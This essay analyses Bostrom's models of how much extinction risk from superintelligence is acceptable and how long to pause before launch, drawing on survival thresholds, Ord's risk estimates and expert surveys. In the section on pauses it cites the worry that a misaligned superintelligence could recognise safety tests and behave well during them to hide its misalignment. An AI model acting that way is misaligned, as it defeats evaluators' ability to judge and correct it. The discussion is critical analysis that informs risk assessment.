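World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence worked, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's mortality hazard at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate people would live for about 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, the average person can expect (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 when

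p < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

This applies the threshold rule to years of life instead of value. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. A 3% risk would require a life expectancy of 40/0.97 = 41.24 years, a gain of about 15 months. Someone who cares only about average lifespan can therefore accept a risk of a few percent without believing that people would live for a thousand years.

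The threshold rises further if life also gets better. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the threshold would be 98.6% for lives of 1,400 years and 66.7% for lives of 60.

Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill healthy young people. But the calculation assumes that everybody gets the treatment and that nobody could get it without superintelligence. If only a tenth of people received it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. If everyone received it, but there was an even chance that ordinary medicine would achieve the same within their lifetimes, baseline life expectancy would be 720 years and the threshold 49%. Several readers of the online version complained that he gives no probability for such advances,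 although he examines how they would change the best launch date.

He also suggests that the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could be 100%, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. This follows only if the survivors also get the long lives, and an AI with goals of its own may have no reason to provide them.

### When waiting pays

In the next model, people can choose when to launch. The risk starts at p₀ and safety research cuts it by a fixed percentage each year. Until the launch, people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch they die at a rate of m₁ = 1/1,400. Waiting makes success more likely but leaves fewer people alive to enjoy it. Bostrom shows that average lifespan is greatest if the launch comes after

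t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch immediately.

By the time waiting stops being worthwhile, the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

This expression does not include the starting risk, so a higher starting risk means a longer wait but does not change the level of risk at which people should launch. They should launch once the risk is below about 19% if it falls by 10% a year, or below 3.4% if it halves every year. Someone who would accept a 97% risk when the only alternative was never to launch should therefore refuse a 4% risk when a year's work would cut it to 2%.

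The best delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow. With a starting risk of 80%, the best delay is about 14 years if the risk falls by 1% or 10% a year, but only 4.6 years if it halves annually. If the risk falls by 0.1% a year, waiting lowers it so little that launching at once is best. The published table wrongly gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the same as its entry for 80%. The formula gives 31.4 years.

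In this model, the remaining wait before launch gets shorter over time, because the risk falls while people wait but the level of risk at which they should launch stays the same. The launch would therefore still come, even though a reader worried that the people alive each year would rerun the model and find the same delay ahead of them.

### Discounting, quality and the worth of extra years

Many people care less about the distant future than about the next few years. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3% a year. Lives averaging 1,400 years then count as about 33 years, and lives averaging 40 years count as about 18. As a result, the highest extinction risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. The best delays also get longer, because discounting shrinks the life people could gain by more than the life they could lose.

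He then makes life after a successful launch twice as good, which raises the now-or-never threshold to 72% and shortens the delays. Discounting can now have the opposite effect, because impatient people want a large enough improvement sooner. But if the risk falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would justify an immediate launch only at a risk below 34%, because above that people would do better to wait and improve their chances of getting it.

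The last refinement is that extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom models this with γ = 0.26, a value taken from research in health economics. This γ applies to years of life, unlike the one in Jones's models, which applies to income. The value of a life then rises with the 0.74 power of its length, adjusted for quality and discounting, so doubling that adjusted length makes a life about 1.67 times as valuable. This lowers the now-or-never threshold to 61%.

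The table gives the best delay if the risk falls by 10% a year. Each column adds one refinement to those before it, except the last, which gives the risk remaining at launch with all of them included.

| Starting risk | Lifespan only | With 3% discounting | Life twice as good | Extra years worth less | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None | 5% |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
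| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 21.4% |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years | 21.6% |

With all the refinements, if the risk starts at 5% or more and halves every year, people should launch once it falls to about 4%. If the risk falls by 90% a year, they should launch once it reaches about 1.3%. How quickly safety research reduces the risk therefore matters much more than any of the refinements, and nobody has measured it.

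A γ of 0.26 also implies quite a high tolerance for risk. Someone with that value would refuse a 50% chance of immediate death in exchange for a chance to double their remaining life, but would accept a 40% chance. Bostrom's highest value for γ, 0.35, would still allow a 36% risk. Suppose instead that a person would accept at most a 10% risk for a doubled life. The same kind of curve then gives a now-or-never threshold of 42% for lives of 1,400 years, and 18% with discounting and doubled quality. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion leaves the overall picture much the same, but he has not tested the case of people this cautious.

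Some people think a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. He accepts that this view would justify delaying superintelligence considerably longer, but he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it, which superintelligence might remove. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that life remains valuable well past seventy, but it provides little evidence about the value of living past 800.

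### A death rate three times too high

The timing models assume that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. In a world of 8.2 billion, that would be about 205 million deaths a year, or 560,000 a day. But Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day in his introduction, or about 62 million a year, 0.76% of humanity.

The two figures differ because the risk of dying rises with age. The average person can have 40 years left while very few people die this year, since most of the world is young. A constant hazard of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the next few years, and those are the deaths that matter when deciding whether to wait.

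Suppose the extinction risk is 5% today and would fall by one percentage point a year. If people launch now, each has a 95% chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits. If they wait a year and 2.5% die in the meantime, the chance is

0.975 × 0.96 = 93.6%,

so they should launch now. If only 0.76% die, it is

0.9924 × 0.96 = 95.3%,

so they should wait. In years of life, launching now is worth 1,330 years on average, while waiting is worth about 1,311 at the first death rate and 1,335 at the second.

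At a starting risk of 5% and the higher death rate, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.4 percentage points. At the actual death rate, the threshold is about 0.7 points, close to the break-even figure of 0.8 that follows from Barnett's way of counting deaths.

The correction also changes the level at which people should stop waiting and launch, if they want only the longest average life:

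| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch below this risk if 2.5% die each year | Launch below this risk if 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true delay would be a little shorter, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Over longer periods, assuming a constant hazard causes the opposite error. With 3% discounting and a 50% risk that falls by only 0.1% a year, the published delay is 142 years. The model implies that about 3% of today's population would still be alive then, but without radical advances in medicine nobody would be.

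The appendices don't resolve this. Appendix A sets the hazard at 1/40 (2.5%) a year to match the life expectancy of 40 years. In Appendix F the hazard can change, but only when the system first becomes available, and only to represent new medicines or new dangers. Bostrom calculates what would happen if mortality dropped to 1/1,400 a year at that point. The actual rate lies between that and 2.5%. In one of his scenarios, the drop lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the risk is 50% when the system first exists, but leaves it at 1.3 years if the risk is 20%.

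The correction matters less for someone who discounts the future and expects a better life after the launch, because they have reasons to hurry besides the fear of dying first. With a 3% discount rate, life twice as good and a risk falling by 10% a year, the risk level at which to launch drops from 25% to 16%. The 97% and 33% thresholds don't change, since they depend only on life expectancy. Even so, the claim that short delays are usually best for people alive today is considerably weaker than it appears from the published tables.

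### A short pause at the end

Safety research may not progress steadily. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the system, they can test it under controlled conditions, correct it and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and by 25% over the following year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years and by 2% a year after that.

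The best pauses below assume that the system is available today and that the middle rate is 5%. The risks at launch are calculated from the assumed rates of progress.

| Risk when the system first exists | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

These pauses all end exactly when progress slows, so the 1.3 years is just the assumed length of the two fast periods. With a starting risk of 50%, a longer period of fast progress would justify a longer pause. The table is a good argument for pausing while research is going well, but it gives no independent estimate of how long that would be.

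Because safety work is most productive after the system exists, Bostrom finds that it can be best to build it sooner and then pause before launching it, or to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose superintelligence would normally arrive in ten years, and its risk is 20% now and falls by 5% a year until then. If people could have the system today, they should take it and pause for 1.3 years. They would then launch nine years earlier than otherwise, at a risk of about 10% rather than about 8%.

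The advice assumes that the only thing lost by hurrying is the safety work that more time would have allowed. A hurried project might also produce a more dangerous system, or leave its developers unable to pause at the planned point. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is a few months. That might cover the 3.6-month pause in the table, but a pause of 1.3 years would need rivals to agree or governments to intervene.

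He fears that a pause could become permanent and that a government moratorium could push the work into military programs. A pause that came too early could also make people less willing to stop later, and if computer hardware kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance more abruptly once work resumed. But he thinks that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries might temporarily suspend large training runs, perhaps with inspectors checking that the main data centers were idle.

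A pause may be dangerous too if AI just short of superintelligence helps people make weapons or start wars. Doubling the death rate during the pause would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months in the 20% case.

Developers could also use the pause to find out how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models this by giving the initial risk one of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%. Developers run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers have less reason to delay systems that seem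 safe.

Such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they help only if the people in charge act on the results. The model also assumes that a dangerous system is always more likely to fail a test than a safe one. Häggström, criticizing a different claim by Amodei, points out that a misaligned superintelligence may hide its misalignment. If a dangerous system can recognize a test and behave well during it, a series of passes could encourage people to launch it.

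### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. A reader of the online version thought this undermined the argument. Suppose someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97% immediately. The average lifespan would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the deal is worth taking under the first model, even though nearly everyone would find it monstrous.

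He replied that it would be highly misleading to say the first model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and the diminishing value of extra years, so he built more complicated models. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress. Even if the victims were chosen at random, some egalitarians would object that the deal would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives.

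The reader answered that the more complicated models have the same problem at lower percentages. For example, if a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, people in the simplest timing model launch when the risk reaches 32%, with a life expectancy of 774 years. The same reasoning would allow them to kill 32% of humanity for certain. The reader added that, for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, a 32% chance of killing everyone is worse than certainly killing 32%.

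Bostrom's point about inequality distinguishes the two cases, but it favors everybody dying together, which few people would prefer to a world with survivors. His point about killing is stronger. People tolerate new medicines that will probably kill a few patients, though they would never let a doctor choose the same number of patients and kill them. Their horror at the massacre comes partly from its deliberateness, so it doesn't automatically extend to a risky launch. However, developers who knowingly launched a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone would be doing much more than allowing technology to progress.

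The exchange shows that a rise in average lifespan is not enough to make a gamble acceptable, but it doesn't prove that every such gamble is as wrong as mass murder.

### Leaving out future generations

The paper shocked Häggström because Bostrom's earlier work had done so much to persuade people that the far future matters. He calls the passage that leaves the interests of future generations to later work "a kind of deniability clause". If critics attack the conclusions as reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what follows from one ethical view, while readers may still take the conclusions as advice. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which question they choose to answer first, especially if a disaster might prevent them from answering the second. He dreads policymakers reading the paper.

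He also remarks that an immediate launch is sometimes best even when the risk is 95%. In the published tables, that happens only in the simplest timing model, and only if waiting would never make the launch safer. With a 3% discount rate, people facing that risk should never launch. His broader criticism doesn't depend on that case, since many other results involve launching at a risk of 10% or 20%.

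In the online discussion, Bostrom said he would not endorse the existing-people view all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible ethical position, and that philosophers can learn something by examining the parts separately. He had already written several papers that considered mainly the impersonal view. This is a reasonable defense of the calculations but a less convincing one of how he presents them, because the surgery comparison and the nautical motto sound like advice to humanity.

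In the PDF, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise people's life expectancy, while in the online version it only "becomes plausible". In both versions, he warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including the possible moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation, though he considers them important.

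Even modest concern for future generations changes the results considerably. The reader who raised the 97% deal also tested the timing model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch time for people alive today is after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32%. If they accepted a life expectancy of 696 years instead of 774, they could wait almost 22 years, and the extinction risk would fall to about 16%.

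## Whether AI would lower humanity's total risk

Concern for future generations can also be a reason to build AI. A nuclear war or an engineered plague could prevent those generations from existing, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might avert such a catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that it could help countries avoid war, counter new biological weapons and predict the effects of decisions that concern the whole world. If AI removed more danger than it added, building it would make humanity more likely to survive. Someone who didn't want to be richer or live longer could still favor it for that reason.

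Aaronson relied partly on this argument when he favored going ahead despite an AI risk of about 2%. He named nuclear war, runaway climate change and ecosystem collapse as the other dangers.

Using AI to prevent a disaster offsets the extinction risk from AI only if the disaster would have wiped out humanity and did not itself come from AI. If one AI stops a plague that terrorists designed with another AI's help, humanity is no safer than it would have been without either AI.

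### The rule for total risk

Let b₀ be the probability that something other than AI destroys humanity this century if nobody builds the AI, and b₁ the probability that something else does so after the AI has succeeded. Without AI, humanity survives the century with probability 1 − b₀. With it, humanity has to survive both the launch and the dangers that remain, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − b₁). Building therefore improves the odds when

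p < 1 − (1 − b₀)/(1 − b₁).

Suppose other dangers carry a 5% chance of extinction this century without AI, and 1% if AI is built and goes well. Building AI then lowers the total risk only if p, the chance that AI itself causes extinction, is below 1 − 0.95/0.99, or about 4%. Building it would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century from 95% to 97% if p is 2%, but lower it to 89% if p is 10%.

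This is the threshold rule with survival as the only thing of value. It gives much lower thresholds than Bostrom's comparison of lifespans, because the most AI can do is eliminate the other dangers. If those amount to 5%, an extinction risk from AI (p) above 5% makes humanity less likely to survive the century, however good life after AI might be.

### How dangerous the world is without AI

The best-known estimates of the other dangers come from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. He repeated the main ones in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), by the blogger MichaelA, discusses the others. All of Ord's estimates are for existential catastrophe, not only extinction, in the next hundred years.

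| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |

Ord puts the total risk, including AI, at roughly one in six, according to AlterNet (2020). The dangers other than AI add up to about 9%, and more than half of that comes from the two categories that are hardest to examine, "unforeseen" and "other". Nobody can describe the unforeseen dangers, and the "other" dangers include dystopias, nanotechnology, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments.

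The three dangers Aaronson names add up to only 0.3% on Ord's figures, so an AI that removed only those would justify a p of about 0.3%. Aaronson must therefore either rate them far higher than Ord does or expect AI to protect people from other dangers too.

Ord rated nuclear war no higher because scientists know of no way in which an all-out war with present arsenals would lead to extinction. In 2024 he thought the nuclear risk had risen and the climate risk had fallen since he wrote the book. But war may be more dangerous than the table's figure for nuclear war suggests. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he estimates that great-power wars effectively pose more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century. Presumably much of that is indirect, since countries at war might develop biological weapons or rush to build AI. An AI that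 kept the peace might then lower existential risk by about a percentage point, minus whatever part of that risk came from AI in the first place.

Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA suspects that even the order of magnitude is uncertain for some of them. The threshold moves almost in step with the estimate:

| Estimate of the other dangers | Total | Threshold if success removes all of it | Threshold if success removes half |
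|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures divided by three | 3% | 3% | 1.5% |
| The example above | 5% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Ord's figures | 9% | 9% | 4.7% |
| Ord's figures tripled, allowing for overlap | 25% | 25% | 14% |

On Ord's central estimates, AI would raise humanity's total risk this century even if its success removed every other danger. He gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is more than all the other dangers combined. That 10% allows for the possibility that nobody builds transformative AI this century, so the risk from building it would be higher.

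These figures don't quite fit the rule, which needs the risk in a world without AI. Ord estimated the dangers of the century as he expected it to unfold, with AI in it. If he expected AI to prevent some pandemics or cause others, his pandemic estimate includes those effects. His 9% also includes dystopias, so it isn't comparable to a p that covers only extinction.

A century is an arbitrary limit, too. If the other dangers stayed at 5% per century without AI and 1% with it, the threshold would be 8% over two centuries and 34% over ten. Looking further ahead strengthens the case for AI only if people would otherwise remain in danger. Ord hopes that treaties, institutions and a more serious attitude to these risks will eventually bring about "existential security", in which the risk is low and stays low. If humanity could achieve that without AI within a century or two, a longer period would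 add little to the threshold.

### Astronomical waste

The total-risk argument makes little difference on the existing-people view. A danger of 5% per century gives someone with forty years left about a 2% chance of dying in a catastrophe, and they are almost certain to die of something else otherwise. The argument matters more on the impersonal view, because the same 5% threatens everyone who might ever live.

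In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people that could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars, and he supposed that each could support ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling them would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would still lose only a tiny fraction of what the future could contain, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

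If civilization could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing everything. If civilization could last only another 10,000 years, cutting the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a century's delay.

Bostrom's argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* supports building AI if that is the only way to reduce humanity's total existential risk. He writes about the value of reducing "net existential risk", which has to include both the danger AI adds and the dangers it removes. But if delay by itself does almost no harm, people should not accept a risk that they could reduce by waiting.

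An AI with a 3% extinction risk would be acceptable under the 4% threshold in the example. If ten years of safety research would lower that risk to 2%, waiting would reduce it by one percentage point. During those years, the other dangers would pose about a 0.5% risk, compared with 0.1% if the AI were already protecting people, so waiting would add about 0.4 percentage points of risk from them.

In this example, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by at least 0.04 percentage points. Counting ordinary deaths as Barnett does gave a break-even figure of about 0.8 percentage points, twenty times as high.

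Bostrom also wrote in the 2003 paper that someone who counts only existing people should care more about speed, because they would have to weigh the risk of those people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. He thought there was at least a 1% chance that technology would let some people then alive survive long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars. His 2026 calculations develop this side of the argument, so they are less of a reversal than Häggström's shocked reaction might suggest.

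### How long to wait

Under Binder's rule, as Bostrom summarizes it, people should delay launching AI while another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by a larger percentage than the year's risk from other dangers, and then launch. Suppose the AI risk is 10% and a year's work would cut it to 9%. The chance of success would rise from 90% to 91%, a proportional gain of 1.1%. If the other dangers amount to 5% a century, the risk from them is only about 0.05% a year, so people should wait.

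If λ is the yearly background danger and r the continuous rate at which the AI risk falls, the launch should come when the risk reaches

p = λ/(λ + r).

| Background danger | Launch risk if AI risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a century | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 9% a century | 8.6% | 0.9% | 0.14% |
| 1% a year | 50% | 8.7% | 1.4% |

With a background danger of 5% a century, launching at a risk of several percent is right only if safety research has almost stalled. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years, by which time the risk is 0.5%. Under the same conditions, a launch is acceptable at a risk of 19% in Bostrom's simplest timing model for existing people, or 6% with the actual death rate. The last row could describe a government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war.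 If it cares only about its own survival, it has reason to launch at about eighteen times the risk that would be best for humanity.

The model assumes that successful AI would permanently end all extinction risk. If the background risk without AI also stays constant forever and the risk from AI can't fall, the rule permits building AI at any extinction risk below 100%, because humanity would otherwise be certain to die out eventually. But it is hard to believe that nobody would manage to reduce the background risk over thousands of years.

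Humanity's total risk could rise or fall over the next few decades. Bostrom expects it to rise as people develop other powerful technologies. He also cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggested in 2020 that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve the odds of long-term survival, even if it raised the risk at first. By this reasoning, AI could reduce total risk just by making people richer, but only if they spent the new wealth on safety faster than the same growth produced new weapons.

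### Dangers that AI would add

So far, the rule has counted AI risk separately from other risks. That separation is doubtful if, as Aaronson expects, AI plays some part in any catastrophe. He also says that the probability of catastrophe from other causes has "certainly not gone down with the rise of AI".

Pandemics are the clearest example of how AI could increase other risks. Very few people want to release a catastrophic bioweapon, but as more people become able to, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to. Ord thinks language models are adding to the number who can by making it easier to learn how to engineer a pathogen, and that they will raise the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove this ability from future systems. Bostrom's other examples of danger from AI just short of superintelligence include swarms of autonomous drones and political instability.

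These dangers would come before any protection from superintelligence. If the years of development in the running example carried an additional 3% risk of such a catastrophe, the threshold for the launch would fall from 4% to about 1%, because the development risk would already have offset most of the expected benefit.

Bostrom replies that more advanced AI could help against the dangers from weaker AI, and that a pause would leave people exposed to them for longer. He is right about a decision made once weaker AI exists. If weaker AI has already raised the other risks from 5% to 8%, and superintelligence would cut them to 1%, then launching superintelligence lowers the total risk as long as the launch itself carries a risk below 7%. But someone deciding whether to start developing AI at all should still use 5% as the baseline. Otherwise, developers could justify a riskier launch by pointing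 to dangers they had created. Today's baseline should include some of the danger from weaker AI, because those systems already exist and nobody can easily recall them, but not the danger from systems yet to be built.

Success could also bring a new danger. MichaelA points out that Ord's estimate for "unaligned AI" might not include systems that obey a malicious or power-hungry group. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence might prevent every war and plague and never lose power. Anyone who counts that as an existential catastrophe must add its probability to b₁. In the example, a 4% chance of it would cancel almost all of the benefit.

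### Protection from narrower tools

People could reduce some of the other dangers without superintelligence. Ord describes two technologies for fighting pandemics. One is metagenomic sequencing, in which a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample from a patient or a sewer and compares it with known organisms, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone had symptoms. The other is cleaner indoor air, through better filters and a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs and may be safe for skin and eyes. Both work against engineered pathogens as well as natural ones, require little from the public, and are no use to an attacker.

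If such tools cut the other dangers in the example from 5% to 3%, the threshold for superintelligence would fall from 4% to 2%. AI could be one of these tools. Ord suggests that developers might do safety research with the help of advanced systems that aren't agents, meaning systems that don't pursue goals of their own in the world. Governments could ban AI agents and still allow most other AI systems.

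The best reply is that existing tools work only against known dangers. Air filters would not prevent nuclear war, and the largest risks on Ord's list include dangers that nobody has foreseen. A superintelligence might recognize those in time. It is less clear that it could prevent wars, because governments start them for political reasons and can ignore good advice. An AI that could impose peace on governments would avoid this problem, but it would need so much power that a mistake in its goals could be fatal.

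### Doubts about the impersonal view

Bostrom's 2003 conclusion holds on most views, utilitarian or not, that count each additional good life as making the world better, whenever it occurs. People who think that nobody is harmed by never being born can reject it. For them, the argument about total risk covers only the small chance that a catastrophe will cut their own lives short.

Even someone who does count future lives may doubt that the future is so valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower, in a paper that Harris summarizes. A small calculation shows how that can be. Count each century humanity survives as 1. If the risk is r in every century, the expected number of centuries still to come is

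(1 − r)/r,

which is 99 when the risk is 1% but only 4 when it is 20%. Preventing one extinction achieves much less in the second world, because another would probably follow soon.

The threshold for the AI gamble depends heavily on how long the protection lasts. If success lowers the risk from 5% to 1% for only one century, the threshold is 4%, as before. If it lowers the risk permanently, humanity's expected survival rises from 19 to 99 centuries, and the threshold for building now instead of never rises to 81%. Jones's threshold rose similarly when he gave the future more weight and assumed lower mortality. But permanent protection would be almost as valuable if it arrived thirty years later, so the 81% threshold doesn't justify hurrying while safety is still improving.

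Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes another part of Bostrom's position, his rule of thumb, Maxipok, that we should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The article argues that many other ways of improving the far future may be worth as much as reducing that risk. If so, the calculation has to include the quality of the future as well as its probability. In the running example, if AI made the future 10% better as well as safer, the highest acceptable extinction risk would rise from 4% to 13%. If a hurried launch made the future just over 4% worse, perhaps by leaving a few companies in charge of it, no extinction risk would be acceptable.

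## Whether a verdict survives uncertainty about the odds

Estimates of the risk from AI run from almost nothing to near certainty, so two people willing to accept the same level of risk can reach opposite verdicts. Even a small difference in the estimate can reverse the verdict, as it does in Jones's first model between a yearly risk of 1% and 2%.

### How far the estimates differ

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organization that collects and compares predictions, brought AI experts together with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports that the median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Someone willing to accept a risk of up to 2% would build the AI on the first estimate and refuse on the second.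 The two groups argued for months but hardly changed their estimates. Both estimates are now dated, since the participants gave them before the release of ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer forecasts, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), cover any disaster in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the probability of this by 2100 at 2% if AI improves slowly, and at 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The 10% figure is closer to what p measures, because AI remains a capable assistant in the slow scenario. But it includes catastrophes short of extinction, so the experts' p is presumably below 10%.

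Wider definitions give still higher estimates. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 if nothing changes.

The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers how likely future advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The group's latest survey, published in September 2026, found a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. They answered in December 2024, so even the newest answers are nearly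 two years old.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None stated | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None stated | 10% | 18.3% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2100 | 2% | – |
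| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | More than a tenth of humanity dies | By 2100 | 10% | – |

The 2024 survey also hints at the researchers' thresholds. When asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the present one and 34% a slower one. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in seven put the risk at 10% or more and still didn't choose a slower pace. Some may think the risk is worth taking, while others may think a slower pace wouldn't reduce it.

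### How far to trust the surveys

Only about a tenth of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, compared with the 15% that AI Impacts reports for 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might be biased towards alarm. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. The most worried members of each group could still have been the most likely to reply. But even if everyone who ignored the 2024 invitation would have answered zero, the mean for all those invited would be about 1.8%, close to Aaronson's limit.

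A more serious problem is that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Their answers depend heavily on the wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. Since their forecasts can differ by 56 years on two such similar questions, they may not have a settled opinion about extinction either.

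Estimates from inside the AI companies tend to be higher. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives more than 10% within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50% without stating a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10%, a risk he considers absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Worried employees are more likely to speak out, so these numbers don't show what their colleagues think. But AI Impacts believes its own survey includes too few people from the leading companies.

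Language models agree with one another much more closely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 models, with a median of 10.0% and nine-tenths of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their answers are far from independent.

### Why the mean decides

Someone who isn't sure what p is can give each possible value a weight according to how likely they think it is. The expected value of building is then the weighted average of (1 − p) × V1. If V1 is the same in every case, this equals

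(1 − mean of p) × V1.

The threshold rule therefore works as before, with the mean in place of p. The median plays no part in it.

If a person thinks a risk of 0.1% and a risk of 20% are equally likely, their mean estimate is 10.05%. If their threshold is 5%, they should refuse, even though they put half their credence on a risk fifty times smaller than the threshold. If success is worth 1, extinction 0 and not building 0.95, then building gains about 0.05 at a risk of 0.1% and loses 0.15 at 20%. Replacing the 0.1% with one in a billion would lower the mean only to 10%. With the original two estimates, the person should build only if their credence in the 20% figure is below about 25%.

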